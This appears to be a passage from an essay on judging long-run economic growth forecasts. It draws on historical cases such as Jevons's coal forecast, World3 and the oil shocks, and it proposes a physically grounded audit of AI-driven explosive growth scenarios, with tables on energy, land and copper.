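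Hindcasts of economic growth are harder to trust, because the modeller usually already knows what happened. A theory devised in 1990 to explain why growth sped up around 1800 will naturally pass a test against data from that period.

A forecast also needs a simple rival to beat. The usual one for growth is that it continues at its past average. A common measure is

skill = 1 − (average error of the forecast / average error of the simple rival)

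A score of zero means the model forecasts no better than the simple baseline, and a negative score means it forecasts worse. The baseline is hard to beat in most decades, but it can never predict a change. In 1750, it would have given the wrong forecast for the next century, even though it had been right for almost every century before.

A forecast range can be too wide or too narrow. One standard score for an 80 percent range adds its width to ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster predicts growth of 1 to 4 percent and another predicts 0 to 30 percent. If growth is 3 percent, the first scores 3 and the second scores 30. If growth is 10 percent, the first scores 63 and the second still scores 30. The narrow range is the better forecast only if growth rarely falls far outside it.

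The biggest difficulty in judging these forecasts is that there are few independent episodes to test them against. World growth has clearly accelerated twice, after the invention of farming and after industrialisation. The two hundred years of annual data since then come from one world economy in one era, so they provide far fewer than two hundred independent tests.

Forecasts of small effects are hard to test too. In one estimate that Cunningham compiles, from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, AI's contribution to annual US productivity growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032. World growth in 2025 was 0.6 points stronger than expected, according to *News in 2025 and World GDP*. Surprises that large could easily hide an effect of 0.2 points, so events may never clearly refute the lowest forecasts.

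The *GATE* paper says that economists have produced too few exercises comparing the past performance of AI growth models, and calls for more. It also suggests a way to test such models sooner. Wages and interest rates partly reflect what people expect, so a model that predicts them could be tested years before the growth is due, but GATE doesn't predict either.

### Jevons on coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons asked how long Britain could keep increasing its use of coal. British mines had produced 83.6 million tons in 1861, and output was growing by about 3.5 percent a year. At that rate, annual output would reach 2,607 million tons in 1961, and by 1970 the country would have burned more coal than geologists thought it had within 4,000 feet of the surface. Jevons concluded that growth would instead have to slow as deeper mines made coal more expensive,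 and that Britain would lose its industrial lead to countries with cheaper coal, especially the United States.

In 1865, Jevons correctly predicted that British coal output could not keep growing at 3.5 percent a year. Output peaked at 287 million tons in 1913, a little over half of what that growth rate would have produced, and was about 190 million in 1961. But he misjudged the alternatives, dismissing petroleum as scarcer than coal. When Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024, its economy was more than ten times as large as in 1865.

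Jevons also argued that more efficient steam engines would increase coal use, an early account of the rebound effect. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) applies this argument to AI. Between 2021 and 2024, the price of getting a fixed test score from a language model fell from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), but total energy use rose.

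### World3

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and colleagues at MIT, simulated the world from 1900 to 2100. Their model, World3, links population, industrial capital, farming, non-renewable resources and pollution. It starts with enough resources for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use, but they become harder to extract as they run down. While at least 60 percent remain, extraction takes 5 percent of industrial capital. It takes 10 percent when half remain, 20 percent when two fifths remain and 50 percent when three tenths remain. With every factory in use,

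industrial output = industrial capital · (1 − share needed to obtain resources) / 3

When three tenths of the resources remain, the same factories produce only a little over half as much as before. Investment can no longer replace what wears out, and output falls. This resembles the net energy cliff. In World3's "standard run", the fall comes early in the twenty-first century. If resources are twice as plentiful, it comes later, and pollution causes it.

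William Nordhaus criticized this kind of model in "Measurement without Data", his 1973 review of World2, Jay Forrester's simpler forerunner of World3. The model's relationships were not based on statistical evidence, it had no prices to make people conserve scarce resources, and its population grew faster as people got richer, although birth rates had generally fallen in rich countries. In a second critique in 1992, he found that steady technical progress could prevent the collapse, and estimated that scarce resources and environmental damage would slow growth by roughly 0.3 percentage points a year.

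Others have defended World3 by comparing it with events. Graham Turner (2008) found that the standard run matched data from 1970 to 2000 better than the book's more optimistic runs. Gaya Herrington (2021), using newer data and a later version of the model, found the closest matches in a run with doubled resources and one with very rapid technical progress. Growth stops within a couple of decades in both, but only the run with doubled resources ends in collapse. Arjuna Nebel and colleagues (2023) adjusted World3's parameters to fit recent data and again got a collapse, with most of the peaks somewhat higher and later.

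These comparisons are weaker evidence than they appear. In most of the runs, population and output grow until early this century. Nobody disputed that growth, and a forecast that everything would grow at its average rate would also have matched the data well. Nebel and colleagues chose their parameters to fit the data, so the good fit does not test the model. World3's distinctive forecast is the downturn. In the standard run, industrial output per head begins to fall around 2015, but actual industrial output per head was higher in 2025 than in 2015. The runs with more resources turn down later and have not yet been confirmed or refuted.

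### The Simon-Ehrlich bet

Julian Simon believed that people would respond to scarcity so well that resources would keep getting cheaper. In 1980 he let Paul Ehrlich choose any raw materials and bet that their inflation-adjusted prices would fall. As Litowitz and colleagues recount, Ehrlich's side picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 of each. World population grew by more than 800 million over the next ten years, but the real prices of all five metals fell. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07 to cover the basket's loss in real value, which was 58 percent of the original $1,000.

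The result of Simon's bet depends heavily on the dates. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that Simon would have lost on four of the five metals if the bet had run from 1980 to 2011, by which time China's building boom had raised prices. Events that had little to do with scarcity also helped Simon. The price of tin fell from $8.72 to $3.88 a pound partly because an international agreement that had supported it collapsed in 1985. The prices of five metals over one decade can't settle whether metals are getting scarcer. But the later rise in metal prices didn't stop economic growth, and world output grew quickly during the price boom of the 2000s.

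### Solar power and nuclear power

Forecasters can also misjudge how quickly people will build new energy supplies. In 2009, when the world had 23 gigawatts of solar panels, the International Energy Agency expected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. The agency had in effect forecast growth of 12 percent a year, but the actual rate was about 40 percent. The agency kept repeating the mistake, usually by assuming that yearly installations would stop growing.

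Forecasts of solar costs were also too pessimistic. Rupert Way and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast these costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6 percent a year and none exceeded 6 percent, but costs fell by 15 percent a year. A simple extrapolation of past costs, of the kind that Farmer and Lafond tested, would have done much better than the detailed energy models.

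In the early 1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency forecast that the world would have between 3,600 and 5,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but actual capacity that year was about 350 gigawatts. Demand for electricity grew more slowly than the agency expected, and reactors became slower and more expensive to build.

Factories mass-produce solar panels and keep improving them, while builders construct each reactor on site under rules that can change during construction. An AI boom would need both kinds of equipment. Forecasts may therefore be too low for panels, batteries and robots, and too high for grids, mines and large power stations.

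### Forecasts of ever faster growth

von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The denominator reaches zero on 13 November 2026, when the formula gives an infinite population. The date passed three weeks ago.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
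| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| November 2026 | Infinite | 8.3 |

The equations "matched past data with startling accuracy" (SSC Podcast, 2019), and they kept doing so for decades. Umpleby checked the forecast in *Science* in 1987, in an article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". By then the growth rate had been falling for about twenty years. The curve no longer described how population grew, but the totals did not show a clear departure from it until the late 1990s. When a curve matches the totals, that is therefore poor evidence that the process behind the curve is still at work.

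*End of the world in 2026?* fits the same kind of curve to newer data and finds that a version with its doomsday around 2100 also looks reasonable. It attributes the original forecast's failure to the lack of finite resources in the model. But population growth slowed mainly because parents in richer and better educated societies chose to have fewer children, and food per person was rising at the time.

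The economist Michael Kremer (1993) proposed an explanation for the long acceleration. More people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people, so a population's growth rate should rise in proportion to its size. He tested this on regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the largest region (Europe, Asia and Africa together) had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. On Flinders Island, the smallest, the people had died out. These regions are unusually good evidence because they developed almost independently, but there are only five of them.

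The simple version of the theory fails after about 1960, when the population was 3.0 billion and growing by about 2 percent a year. If growth had kept rising in proportion to population, as the theory predicts, today's population of 8.3 billion would be growing by 5.5 percent a year, but the actual rate is below 1 percent. Kremer allowed for this slowdown by letting population growth fall again at high incomes.

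David Roodman (2020), then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a similar model to world output over the past 12,000 years and included random shocks. In his median projection, output becomes infinite in 2047. He treated that as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run rather than as a date to plan for. A curve of this type that reaches infinity in 2047 would be growing by roughly 5 to 10 percent a year today, depending on its exponent. Actual world growth has slowed from about 5 percent a year in the 1960s to a little over 3 percent.

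Erdil and Besiroglu think the theory behind these curves explains both the acceleration and its end, since slower population growth should bring slower growth in output. They concede that researchers dispute the reliability of figures for distant centuries. Economists often calculated early output by multiplying population by a guess at income per head, so a good fit to output largely repeats the fit to population. If the theory is right, AI workers could restart the acceleration, as Davidson argues. The record since 1960 is consistent with this but doesn't test it.

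### Nordhaus's tests and expert projections

Nordhaus (2021) looked for early signs of an economic singularity, in which computing makes growth accelerate without limit. He reasoned that this requires information and computing to replace other inputs easily. If they do, computing should take a growing share of spending as it gets cheaper, capital should take a growing share of income, and productivity growth should speed up. Most of his indicators did not move that way, and the few that did moved so slowly that they implied a singularity about a century away. His data end before the present AI boom, so the tests are worth repeating. They are better than curve-fitting because they check the mechanism and can show that a predicted singularity is not on course before its date arrives.

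Long-run projections by economists and official bodies usually assume that growth continues smoothly. Their worst errors come from extending an unusually good period. The 1961 edition of Paul Samuelson's economics textbook suggested that Soviet output might overtake American output between 1984 and 1997. The 1980 edition moved the dates to 2002 and 2012, but the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers (2014) found that a country's growth in one decade only weakly predicts its growth in the next, and that very fast growth usually falls back towards the world average.

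Official forecasts for a single rich country have had smaller errors. By 2014 the US Congressional Budget Office had cut its 2007 projection of the economy's potential output in 2017 by 7.3 percent, or about three quarters of a percentage point of growth a year. That error is serious for a government budget but small compared with the disagreement about how much growth AI will add.

### How coal replaced land

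In the Industrial Revolution, coal-burning technology made production depend much less on land, a scarce physical input. Land had previously supplied nearly all energy, as food for workers, fodder for animals and wood for fires. Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, who wrote while industrialisation was under way, expected scarce land to hold down wages and push up rents. This described the past well, since in England before 1600 wages rose only when population fell.

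Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson (2025) estimated a model of the English economy using centuries of data on wages, population, capital and land rents. They found no productivity growth before 1600, modest growth from then until about 1800, and much faster growth afterwards. Population rose by about 45 percent between 1750 and 1800, which under medieval conditions would have cut wages by more than a quarter, but wages roughly held steady. Over the next sixty years they grew by more than in the previous two hundred years. Land rents hardly changed, although having more people and machines on the same land should have raised them sharply. The most natural explanation is that production had come to need less land per unit of output.

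The historian Tony Wrigley estimated that an acre of woodland could supply about as much heat each year as a ton of coal. On that basis, matching the heat from the 83.6 million tons in Jevons's figures would have taken a year's wood from about 84 million acres, roughly one and a half times the area of Great Britain.

Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke compared European cities near coalfields with cities far from them. Being near coal made little difference to city growth before steam technology spread, but they attribute at least 60 percent of the growth in European city populations between 1750 and 1900 to it. To rule out the possibility that prosperous places had looked harder for coal, they also used the location of rocks from the period when most coal formed.

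David Stern and Astrid Kander (2012) used two centuries of Swedish data to test whether energy belongs in a growth model. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of about 0.65 between energy and a bundle of capital and labour. Growing energy supplies explain much of Sweden's growth until the mid-twentieth century, but technology that made workers more productive mattered more after 1950.

Energy can limit growth in one period and matter little in another even if the elasticity never changes. If the energy supply is fixed, the ceiling formula for a scarce input allows output to grow up to 260-fold when energy starts at 5 percent of costs, but only 3.6-fold when it starts at half. Energy was once so expensive that its supply held back the whole economy. It then became cheap enough that economists could leave it out of their models and still get good results. Those models could go wrong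 again if growth made energy scarce.

Gregory Clark and David Jacks (2007) dispute coal's importance. They found that British mine owners' rents were tiny compared with national income, and concluded that owning coal contributed almost nothing to the growth in incomes. But this repeats the cost-share argument. Low rents show that coal was plentiful, but they are little evidence of what would have happened without it. Clark and Jacks make a stronger argument that mining could have expanded before 1760. If so, coal alone can't explain why growth began when it did. Coal removed a limit on growth that had already started for other reasons.

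### The oil shocks

The oil price rises of the 1970s tested the argument that an input's share of costs measures its importance. Prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974 and more than doubled again at the end of the decade. Crude oil was worth 1.8 percent of world output in 1972, and the economist James Hamilton estimates that the worst loss of supply, in late 1973, was about 7.5 percent. Multiplying the two figures gives the loss of output implied by the argument, 0.14 percent. World growth actually fell from more than 6 percent in 1973 to less than 1 percent in 1975.

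Oil did not cause all of that fall. Central banks raised interest rates to fight inflation, and Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Mark Watson (1997) argued that this caused much of the decline in the United States. Using a model in which industries can't easily replace oil, David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi (2019) estimated that the direct effect of oil was about three times what the simple multiplication implies, but still less than 1 percent of world output.

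The change in oil's cost share is cleaner evidence. Cobb-Douglas implies a constant share, but oil's rose from 1.8 percent of world output to 7.6 percent by 1979, so the elasticity of substitution was clearly below 1 over those years. The share fell back to around 2 percent by 1986, as drivers bought smaller cars, power companies switched fuels and new oil fields opened.

Oil was cheap again in the decade after 1986, yet US productivity growth stayed slow until the mid-1990s. This is evidence against the view that energy is the main source of growth.

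In 2026, war in the Middle East disrupted energy supplies. The IMF compared the shock's severity with the 1974 crisis but judged the world economy to be more resilient now, according to Trading Economics' *IMF Sees Global Growth Slowing to 3.2% in 2025*. The World Bank's *Global Monthly July 2026* (2026) reports that oil briefly rose above $100 a barrel in July and that European gas prices rose by about 50 percent that month. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) forecast growth of 3.0 percent for the year, down from an average of 3.5 percent in 2024 and 2025. The slowdown is far milder than in 1974, partly because the world now uses much less oil per dollar of output, as one would expect after fifty years of substitution, and partly because of the AI investment boom, which the IMF says offset some of the damage.

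### GATE and recorded growth

GATE's simulations start in 2025 and reach 23 percent growth in 2027, so their early path can now be compared with actual growth. The world economy grew 3.4 percent in 2025, and the IMF expects 3.1 percent for 2026, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The IMF expects slower growth in 2027, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). World growth would have to rise more than sevenfold within a year to reach GATE's figure. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of that at about one in a thousand.

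The simpler forecast has been far more accurate. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) projected global growth of 3.1 percent for 2026, which matches the IMF's current estimate. The match was partly luck, because the war lowered growth while the AI boom raised it.

Epoch AI presents GATE's results as conditional on the model's assumptions and not as its own forecasts, so this is not a failed prediction. But the comparison does show that the model went wrong first on investment. The $25 trillion that GATE's planner invests in AI in 2025 is more than 60 times the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle that year. Potlogea and Ho report that adding uncertain investors and weaker incentives for research lowers the model's figure only from 24 to around 15 percent of world output. They can't identify the main reason for the gap, and they take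 it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. It is at least as good evidence that the model omits something investors can see.

The GATE model leaves out some physical limits. If half of the $25 trillion went into data centres at Van Nieuwerburgh's cost of $41 billion per gigawatt, they would need about 300 gigawatts, a quarter of all US generating capacity, in a single year. The GATE paper names electricity as a limit that its cost formulas don't fully capture, and says that including such limits could substantially change the timing of AI's spread. The model also doesn't let AI speed up general technical progress, partly because growth would then become so extreme that the model would probably need limits on energy, heat and materials.

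Nobody invested on GATE's scale, so its claim about how such investment would affect growth remains untested. A hindcast could test the investment side now by starting GATE in 2015, when far less computing went into AI, and comparing its planned spending for the following decade with what companies actually spent.

### Two kinds of error

Forecasters who included physical limits were often right that a particular input could not keep growing as before. Malthus and Ricardo were right about the limits of land in the past, and Jevons was right about British coal. But they assumed that the only substitutes were the ones they knew about. They relied too heavily on lists of known resources, and the energy agencies that underestimated solar power did the same with current costs and building rates. All of them tended to forecast too little growth, and those who gave dates for a downturn did worst.

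Forecasters who left out physical limits usually assumed that the past causes of growth would continue. Von Foerster's population forecast failed because families became smaller, and Samuelson's forecast of Soviet growth failed because the Soviet system could no longer sustain it. Neither failure came from a shortage of energy or materials, so adding those inputs would not have corrected either forecast. GATE's error about investment is different and closer to the error in old forecasts of nuclear power. The model moves money into a new industry faster than real investors and builders do.

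No forecaster in either camp has correctly predicted a large acceleration in world growth before it happened. The two energy episodes are more useful for judging AI forecasts than either camp's record. Coal shows that growth can speed up greatly once production stops depending on a scarce input, although the change took most of a century. The worst damage from the oil shocks lasted a few years, and the adjustment took about a decade. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would double nearly four times during an adjustment that long.

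## What a physically grounded forecast must contain

Many older forecasts went wrong by treating known reserves and present costs as fixed. A better model would let people expand the supply of energy, metals and machines, but only after a delay and by using energy, metals and machines already produced.

Nearly all the data for such a model are public. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes input-output tables and accounts of each industry's equipment, and the OECD covers other rich countries. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) has data on energy, USGS (2026) on minerals, and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) on land. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) summarises research on warming, and the IEA tracks data centres.

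### The parts of the model

In the table, g is the growth rate, T the energy payback time and L the average construction lag.

| Part | What to represent | Equation or rule | Public data | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy supply | Power stations, wells and panels, and the energy needed to make them | Share of energy spent on expansion = g · T · e^(gL) | Energy Institute; studies of payback times | Supply grows faster than this allows, without outside energy |
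| Machine stocks | Machines and buildings in each industry | Next year's stock = stock − wear + new capacity; output ≤ stock / capital needed per unit | BEA, OECD | Industries outgrow their capacity for years without new equipment |
| Building times | The delay before new capacity starts work | Capacity opening now = capacity begun L years ago | Grid connection queues; construction records | Capacity regularly opens sooner than the model allows |
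| Minerals | Poorer ore, better mining methods and substitutes | Cost per tonne = smelting + mining · (old grade / new grade) · technology, up to the cost of a substitute | USGS | Grades fall as expected but costs do not follow the curve |
| Land and climate | Land for energy, emissions, and damage from warming | Land = solar power / 10 watts per m²; warming = 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO₂; damage lowers output | FAO, IPCC | Losses after hot years fall outside the predicted range |
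| AI's power and chips | Chips in use and the electricity they need | Electricity = computing · energy per operation; chips = old + new − retired | IEA; chip makers' accounts | Data centres' metered electricity differs widely from what chip sales imply |
| Substitution | Low elasticities at first, higher ones later | Elasticity rises from its short-run to its long-run value over about ten years | Energy prices and spending since the 1960s | An input's cost share stays constant through a severe shortage |
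| Energy intensity | Energy needs of each industry | Energy use = sum of (industry output · energy per unit) | IEA, BEA | Intensity falls fast while heavy industry's share of output rises |
| Saving and demand | What households, firms and governments buy | World output = consumption + investment + government purchases | National accounts | Returns on capital rise but investment does not |

A forecast probably needs to separate only about 70 industries. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, going from 398 industries to 71 lowers the maximum growth rate at emergency use from 0.79 to 0.71 a year, a small change compared with the effect of construction lags or saving. But a few products, such as large transformers and the machines that print advanced chips, need their own entries.

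The minerals formula needs a technology term because mining methods have improved as ores got poorer. *Acid test* reports that average copper grades have fallen by 40 percent since 1991. That alone would have raised the cost of mining and milling a tonne of copper by two thirds. How steeply costs rise also depends on which stages of production are counted. A study of 34 metals, cited in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, found that halving the grade raises energy use across the whole supply chain by only about half.

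A forecast must derive energy intensity from the mix of industries, since a boom in services would need far less energy than a boom in robot factories. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA expects AI-driven growth mostly in knowledge-intensive services and rich countries, and estimates that this growth would raise world energy demand in 2035 by only 1 to 4 percent.

All parts of the forecast must also share the same pool of investment. In the faster case of the climate model by Ye and colleagues, AI is so profitable that it draws investment away from other industries. Machines in those industries wear out faster than firms replace them, so emissions outside computing fall for a time. A model that added an AI boom to an otherwise unchanged economy would not show this drop.

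### What matters over 5, 20 and 100 years

A five-year forecast mainly needs building times, existing machine stocks, power and chips for AI, short-run elasticities and saving. It can leave out ore grades, climate damage and total land area. If growth is slow, it can also omit energy payback times, because expanding the energy supply then uses only a few percent of the energy produced.

Over 20 years, firms can replace most of their equipment and open new mines. Payback times, mineral cost curves, long-run elasticities and the mix of industries become important, and a forecast can leave out today's queues for turbines and memory chips. Limits on emissions could determine which energy sources are available.

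A 100-year forecast mainly needs to account for land, climate, waste heat and how far energy use per unit of output can fall. Modeling construction lags and separate industries adds little, since nobody knows what the industries will be. Such a forecast can only give a wide range.

A 20-year forecast of explosive growth needs the parts that normally belong in a 100-year forecast. At 30 percent annual growth, output increases about 190-fold in 20 years, which is more than it would increase in 100 years at 5 percent (about 130-fold).

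### An audit of 30 percent growth for ten years

Suppose someone forecasts that world output will grow by 30 percent a year for ten years. Output would rise 13.8-fold. If energy intensity fell by 2 percent a year, energy use would rise 11.3-fold, from about 20 terawatts to 225.

Agencies differ on the starting figure. The IEA puts energy use in 2025 at 655 exajoules, or an average of 20.8 terawatts, according to Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026). The Energy Institute's figure is just over 600 exajoules, or 19 terawatts, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source*. The gap equals about four months of growth at this growth rate, so it hardly affects the audit.

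#### Energy for building energy supply

Energy use would grow by 27 percent a year, which is a continuous rate of 0.242. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a payback time of about 1.6 years for present solar power. At that payback time, 38 percent of all energy would go into expanding the supply, and the rest of the economy would have about seven times as much energy as now, instead of 11 times.

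That is possible, but it assumes that new equipment starts work at once. The share of energy used for expansion rises to 48 percent with an average lag of one year, 62 percent with two years, and 100 percent with four. A longer payback time would also raise the share. Lemoine (2025) uses an EROI of 7.75 for solar power, which implies a payback time of 3.2 years for equipment that lasts 25 years. Expansion would then take 78 percent of all energy even without a lag.

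#### Land and copper

At 10 watts per square metre, solar farms supplying 225 terawatts would cover about 23 million square kilometres, nearly a quarter of the world's habitable land. Electric motors and heat pumps could perhaps halve the area. Better panels packed closely together could reduce it further. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that its minimal solar power system could deliver 6,000 terawatts if it covered all land, or roughly 40 watts per square metre. At that density, 225 terawatts would need less than 6 million square kilometres.

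If copper use per unit of output also fell by 2 percent a year, then within ten years people would have to add 4.6 billion tonnes to the 450 million now in use. That is about three times the unmined copper in all identified deposits. The forecast therefore requires aluminium to replace most of the copper, or new designs that need much less of it.

The amount of copper needed for solar power depends heavily on the design. The minimal system would need about 200 million tonnes to deliver 225 terawatts. Present solar farms use roughly 3 tonnes per megawatt of peak capacity and would need about 4.5 billion tonnes to deliver the same power. But the minimal system would also take more than three times the world's known reserves of both iodine and caesium. Producers could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost, and other solar cells may work without caesium.

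#### The first year

The forecast is least plausible at its start. Energy supply would have to grow by about 180 exajoules in the first year, but the IEA reports that energy demand grew by only 8 exajoules in 2025.

Solar power could not fill the gap in time. The world added a record 800 gigawatts of renewable capacity in 2025, about three quarters of it solar, according to GreentechLead's *Global Energy Demand Growth Slows in 2025*. If panels average 15 percent of their peak output, the panels added that year deliver about 0.09 terawatts. The forecast requires another 5.5 terawatts in its first year, or about 2.7 if electrification halves the energy needed, which is 30 to 60 times as much. Even if solar installation kept growing 44 percent a year, as it did from 2020 to 2024, it would take nine to eleven years to reach that scale.

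A forecast of ten years of 30 percent growth starting now therefore fails the audit. A forecast of the same growth could pass if the growth started after a long build-up of solar factories, grids and mines, lags were short, and aluminium replaced much of the copper.

#### Slower growth and other intensities

At 5 percent growth, output would rise 1.6-fold in ten years and energy use would rise by a third, to 27 terawatts. Expansion would use 4 or 5 percent of all energy, even with a four-year lag. It would require about 150 million tonnes of extra copper, less than seven years of mine production at the present rate. Energy supply would have to grow more than twice as fast as in 2025, which is demanding but not extraordinary.

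The table varies the assumption about energy intensity. The 1.1 percent decline is the long-run average implied by Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy*, which reports that energy use has grown sixfold and the world economy fourteenfold since the early 1950s. The land figures assume that solar farms supply all the energy at 10 watts per square metre, and the energy shares assume no lag.

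| Energy intensity per year | 30% growth: terawatts after ten years | Energy spent on expansion | Land (million km²) | 5% growth: terawatts after ten years | Energy spent on expansion | Land (million km²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 2% | 336 | 44% | 34 | 40 | 11% | 4.0 |
| Falls 1.1% | 247 | 39% | 25 | 29 | 6% | 2.9 |
| Falls 2% | 225 | 38% | 23 | 27 | 4% | 2.7 |
| Falls 4% | 183 | 35% | 18 | 22 | 1% | 2.2 |
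| Falls 10% | 96 | 25% | 10 | 11 | 0% | 1.1 |

In the forecast of 30 percent annual growth, cutting energy use per unit of output by 4 percent a year instead of 2 percent offsets less than one year of growth over a decade. Even with a 10 percent annual cut, total energy use after ten years would be nearly five times today's level. In the 5 percent forecast, total energy use rises with a 2 percent annual cut, stays roughly constant with 4 percent and falls with 10 percent.

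### A comparative hindcast

Passing an audit shows only that growth is physically possible. To test whether physical inputs improve forecasts, researchers could run three forecasts from the same past dates: the full model, the same model without its physical inputs, and a trend that continues the average growth of the previous 30 years.

Researchers would have to choose the equations, and the rules for estimating each number, before the test. They would then give the models data up to 1900, 1950 and mid-1973, using the figures for reserves and costs that people had at the time. Each model would forecast output, energy use and energy's cost share 5, 20 and 50 years ahead, with a range around each forecast. Researchers could then score the forecasts and their ranges against those of the simple trend.

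A forecast starting in 1900 would test whether the model can handle the spread of oil and electricity. Data for that period are sparse, so the model would need a simpler version with perhaps five industries. A forecast starting in 1950 could use the US input-output table for 1947, the earliest that *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses. Energy became cheaper over the two decades after 1950, so the version without physical inputs would probably forecast output about as well as the full model.

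The 1973 test would use data ending just before the oil embargo. No economic model could have predicted the embargo, so this test needs a second round in which researchers provide the amount of oil the world actually received as an input. Only the full model could use that information. If it still failed to forecast output and prices over the next five years better than the version without energy, that would be strong evidence for leaving energy out of ordinary growth forecasts.

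Researchers already know what happened after each date, and this knowledge can influence their choices. They could reduce the problem by developing the model with US data and then testing it, unchanged, on Japan, Sweden and South Korea. Binder recounts a rarer kind of success, in which Leontief correctly projected US steel needs before the outcome was known.

These tests also have to include workers, because labour limited growth in all three periods. They can't directly test an economy in which robots do the work. The closest substitutes are industries and countries that grew very fast, such as American aircraft production from 1940, China from 2000 and solar manufacturing. A model that overestimated how quickly they could expand would probably overestimate an AI boom too.

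### Indicators for the next few years

Slow growth now is weak evidence against explosive growth later, since AI has not yet automated physical work. A more informative sign is how much supply grows when companies spend more. The useful measures of supply are gigawatts, chips and robots rather than dollars, because part of any increase in spending may only pay for higher prices.

The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts that world electricity demand will grow by 3.8 percent in 2027. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the US has 20 million robots about four years after full automation and hundreds of millions after eight. The series cites an Epoch AI estimate that manufacturers worldwide could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged.

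Robot prices may give an earlier signal. Davidson and Hadshar cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs recently fell by 40 percent a year, faster than the 15 to 20 percent the bank had forecast. The price of a $100,000 robot would fall to $30,000 in a little over two years at the faster rate, compared with five to seven years at the forecast rates.

The thresholds in this table are suggestions.

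| Indicator | Latest figure | Would favour fast growth | Would favour binding physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| World electricity supply | Up 3% in 2025 | Growth above 10% a year soon after robots spread | Growth stays below 5% while power prices climb |
| Humanoid robots | 5–15 million a year by 2030 judged plausible | Output doubles yearly and prices keep falling | Motors, magnets or batteries become scarce and prices stop falling |
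| Memory for AI chips | Shortage until at least the end of 2027 | New plants end the shortage in 2028 | Shortage continues although new plants have opened |
| Gas turbines | Orders up 70% in 2025 | Deliveries catch up with orders by 2030 | Waits remain at about five years |
| US investment in structures, equipment and housing | About 13% of output | Share passes 20% and keeps rising | Data centres grow mainly by displacing other construction |

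The memory shortage is the earliest test of models that assume short lags. If chip makers respond to very high prices by greatly expanding output within two or three years, those models will look more reasonable, though expansion in one industry would be limited evidence about the whole economy.

### The case for simpler models

More detail can make a forecast worse. Each estimated number adds error, and a table of 398 industries has more than 158,000 entries. Ben Golub's review of GATE for Epoch AI recommended a stripped-down model that shows one main result clearly. He also asked how the conclusions would change if software and hardware progress eventually levelled off, as "logistic curves masquerading as exponential" would.

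This objection applies strongly to elasticities and future technology, which modellers have to estimate from limited data. It applies less to input-output tables, which statisticians compile from firms' reported purchases. Modellers could start with a few equations and keep an added part only if it improves the hindcast or changes forecast annual growth by more than, say, 1 percentage point.

Another objection is that physical quantities respond to prices. Sceptics must also explain why shortages would cap growth now when, as Davidson and Hadshar point out, they have not done so before. The best explanation is that growth would be too fast for supply and substitution to keep up. As Litowitz and colleagues write, "substitution requires time, capital, and physical alternatives." They cite the mining executive Robert Friedland, who says that 3 percent growth would require the world to mine as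 much copper in two decades as in all of history. If copper use grew by 30 percent a year, the world would need that much in less than nine years, about half the time a new mine now takes to go from discovery to production. A good model therefore includes both the response to prices and how long that response takes.

A simple model may also be enough to set bounds. Trammell and Korinek's conclusion that full automation would greatly raise growth does not depend on details about copper or power lines. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proposes an even simpler test for AI itself. If AI's rate of improvement rises more than proportionally with its capability, its progress could run away unless limits such as power or data transfer stop it. AI companies could use their own records to check whether the rate is rising this way.

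Physical upper bounds on growth can rule out impossible claims, but they are often too loose for forecasting. With present solar technology, *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a maximum continuous growth rate of 0.48 a year, or 62 percent annual growth, before accounting for construction lags and consumption. That bound allows both 5 and 30 percent growth. To choose between them, a forecaster needs to know how large the energy and machinery industries are now and how fast they can expand.

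For growth of 2 or 3 percent over a few years, the simple trend is probably still the best choice. For 30 percent growth, the audit used little more than a payback time, a lag, an intensity trend and the present size of a few industries, and it found serious problems. Keeping a forecast simple justifies leaving out most of the 398 industries, but not energy.
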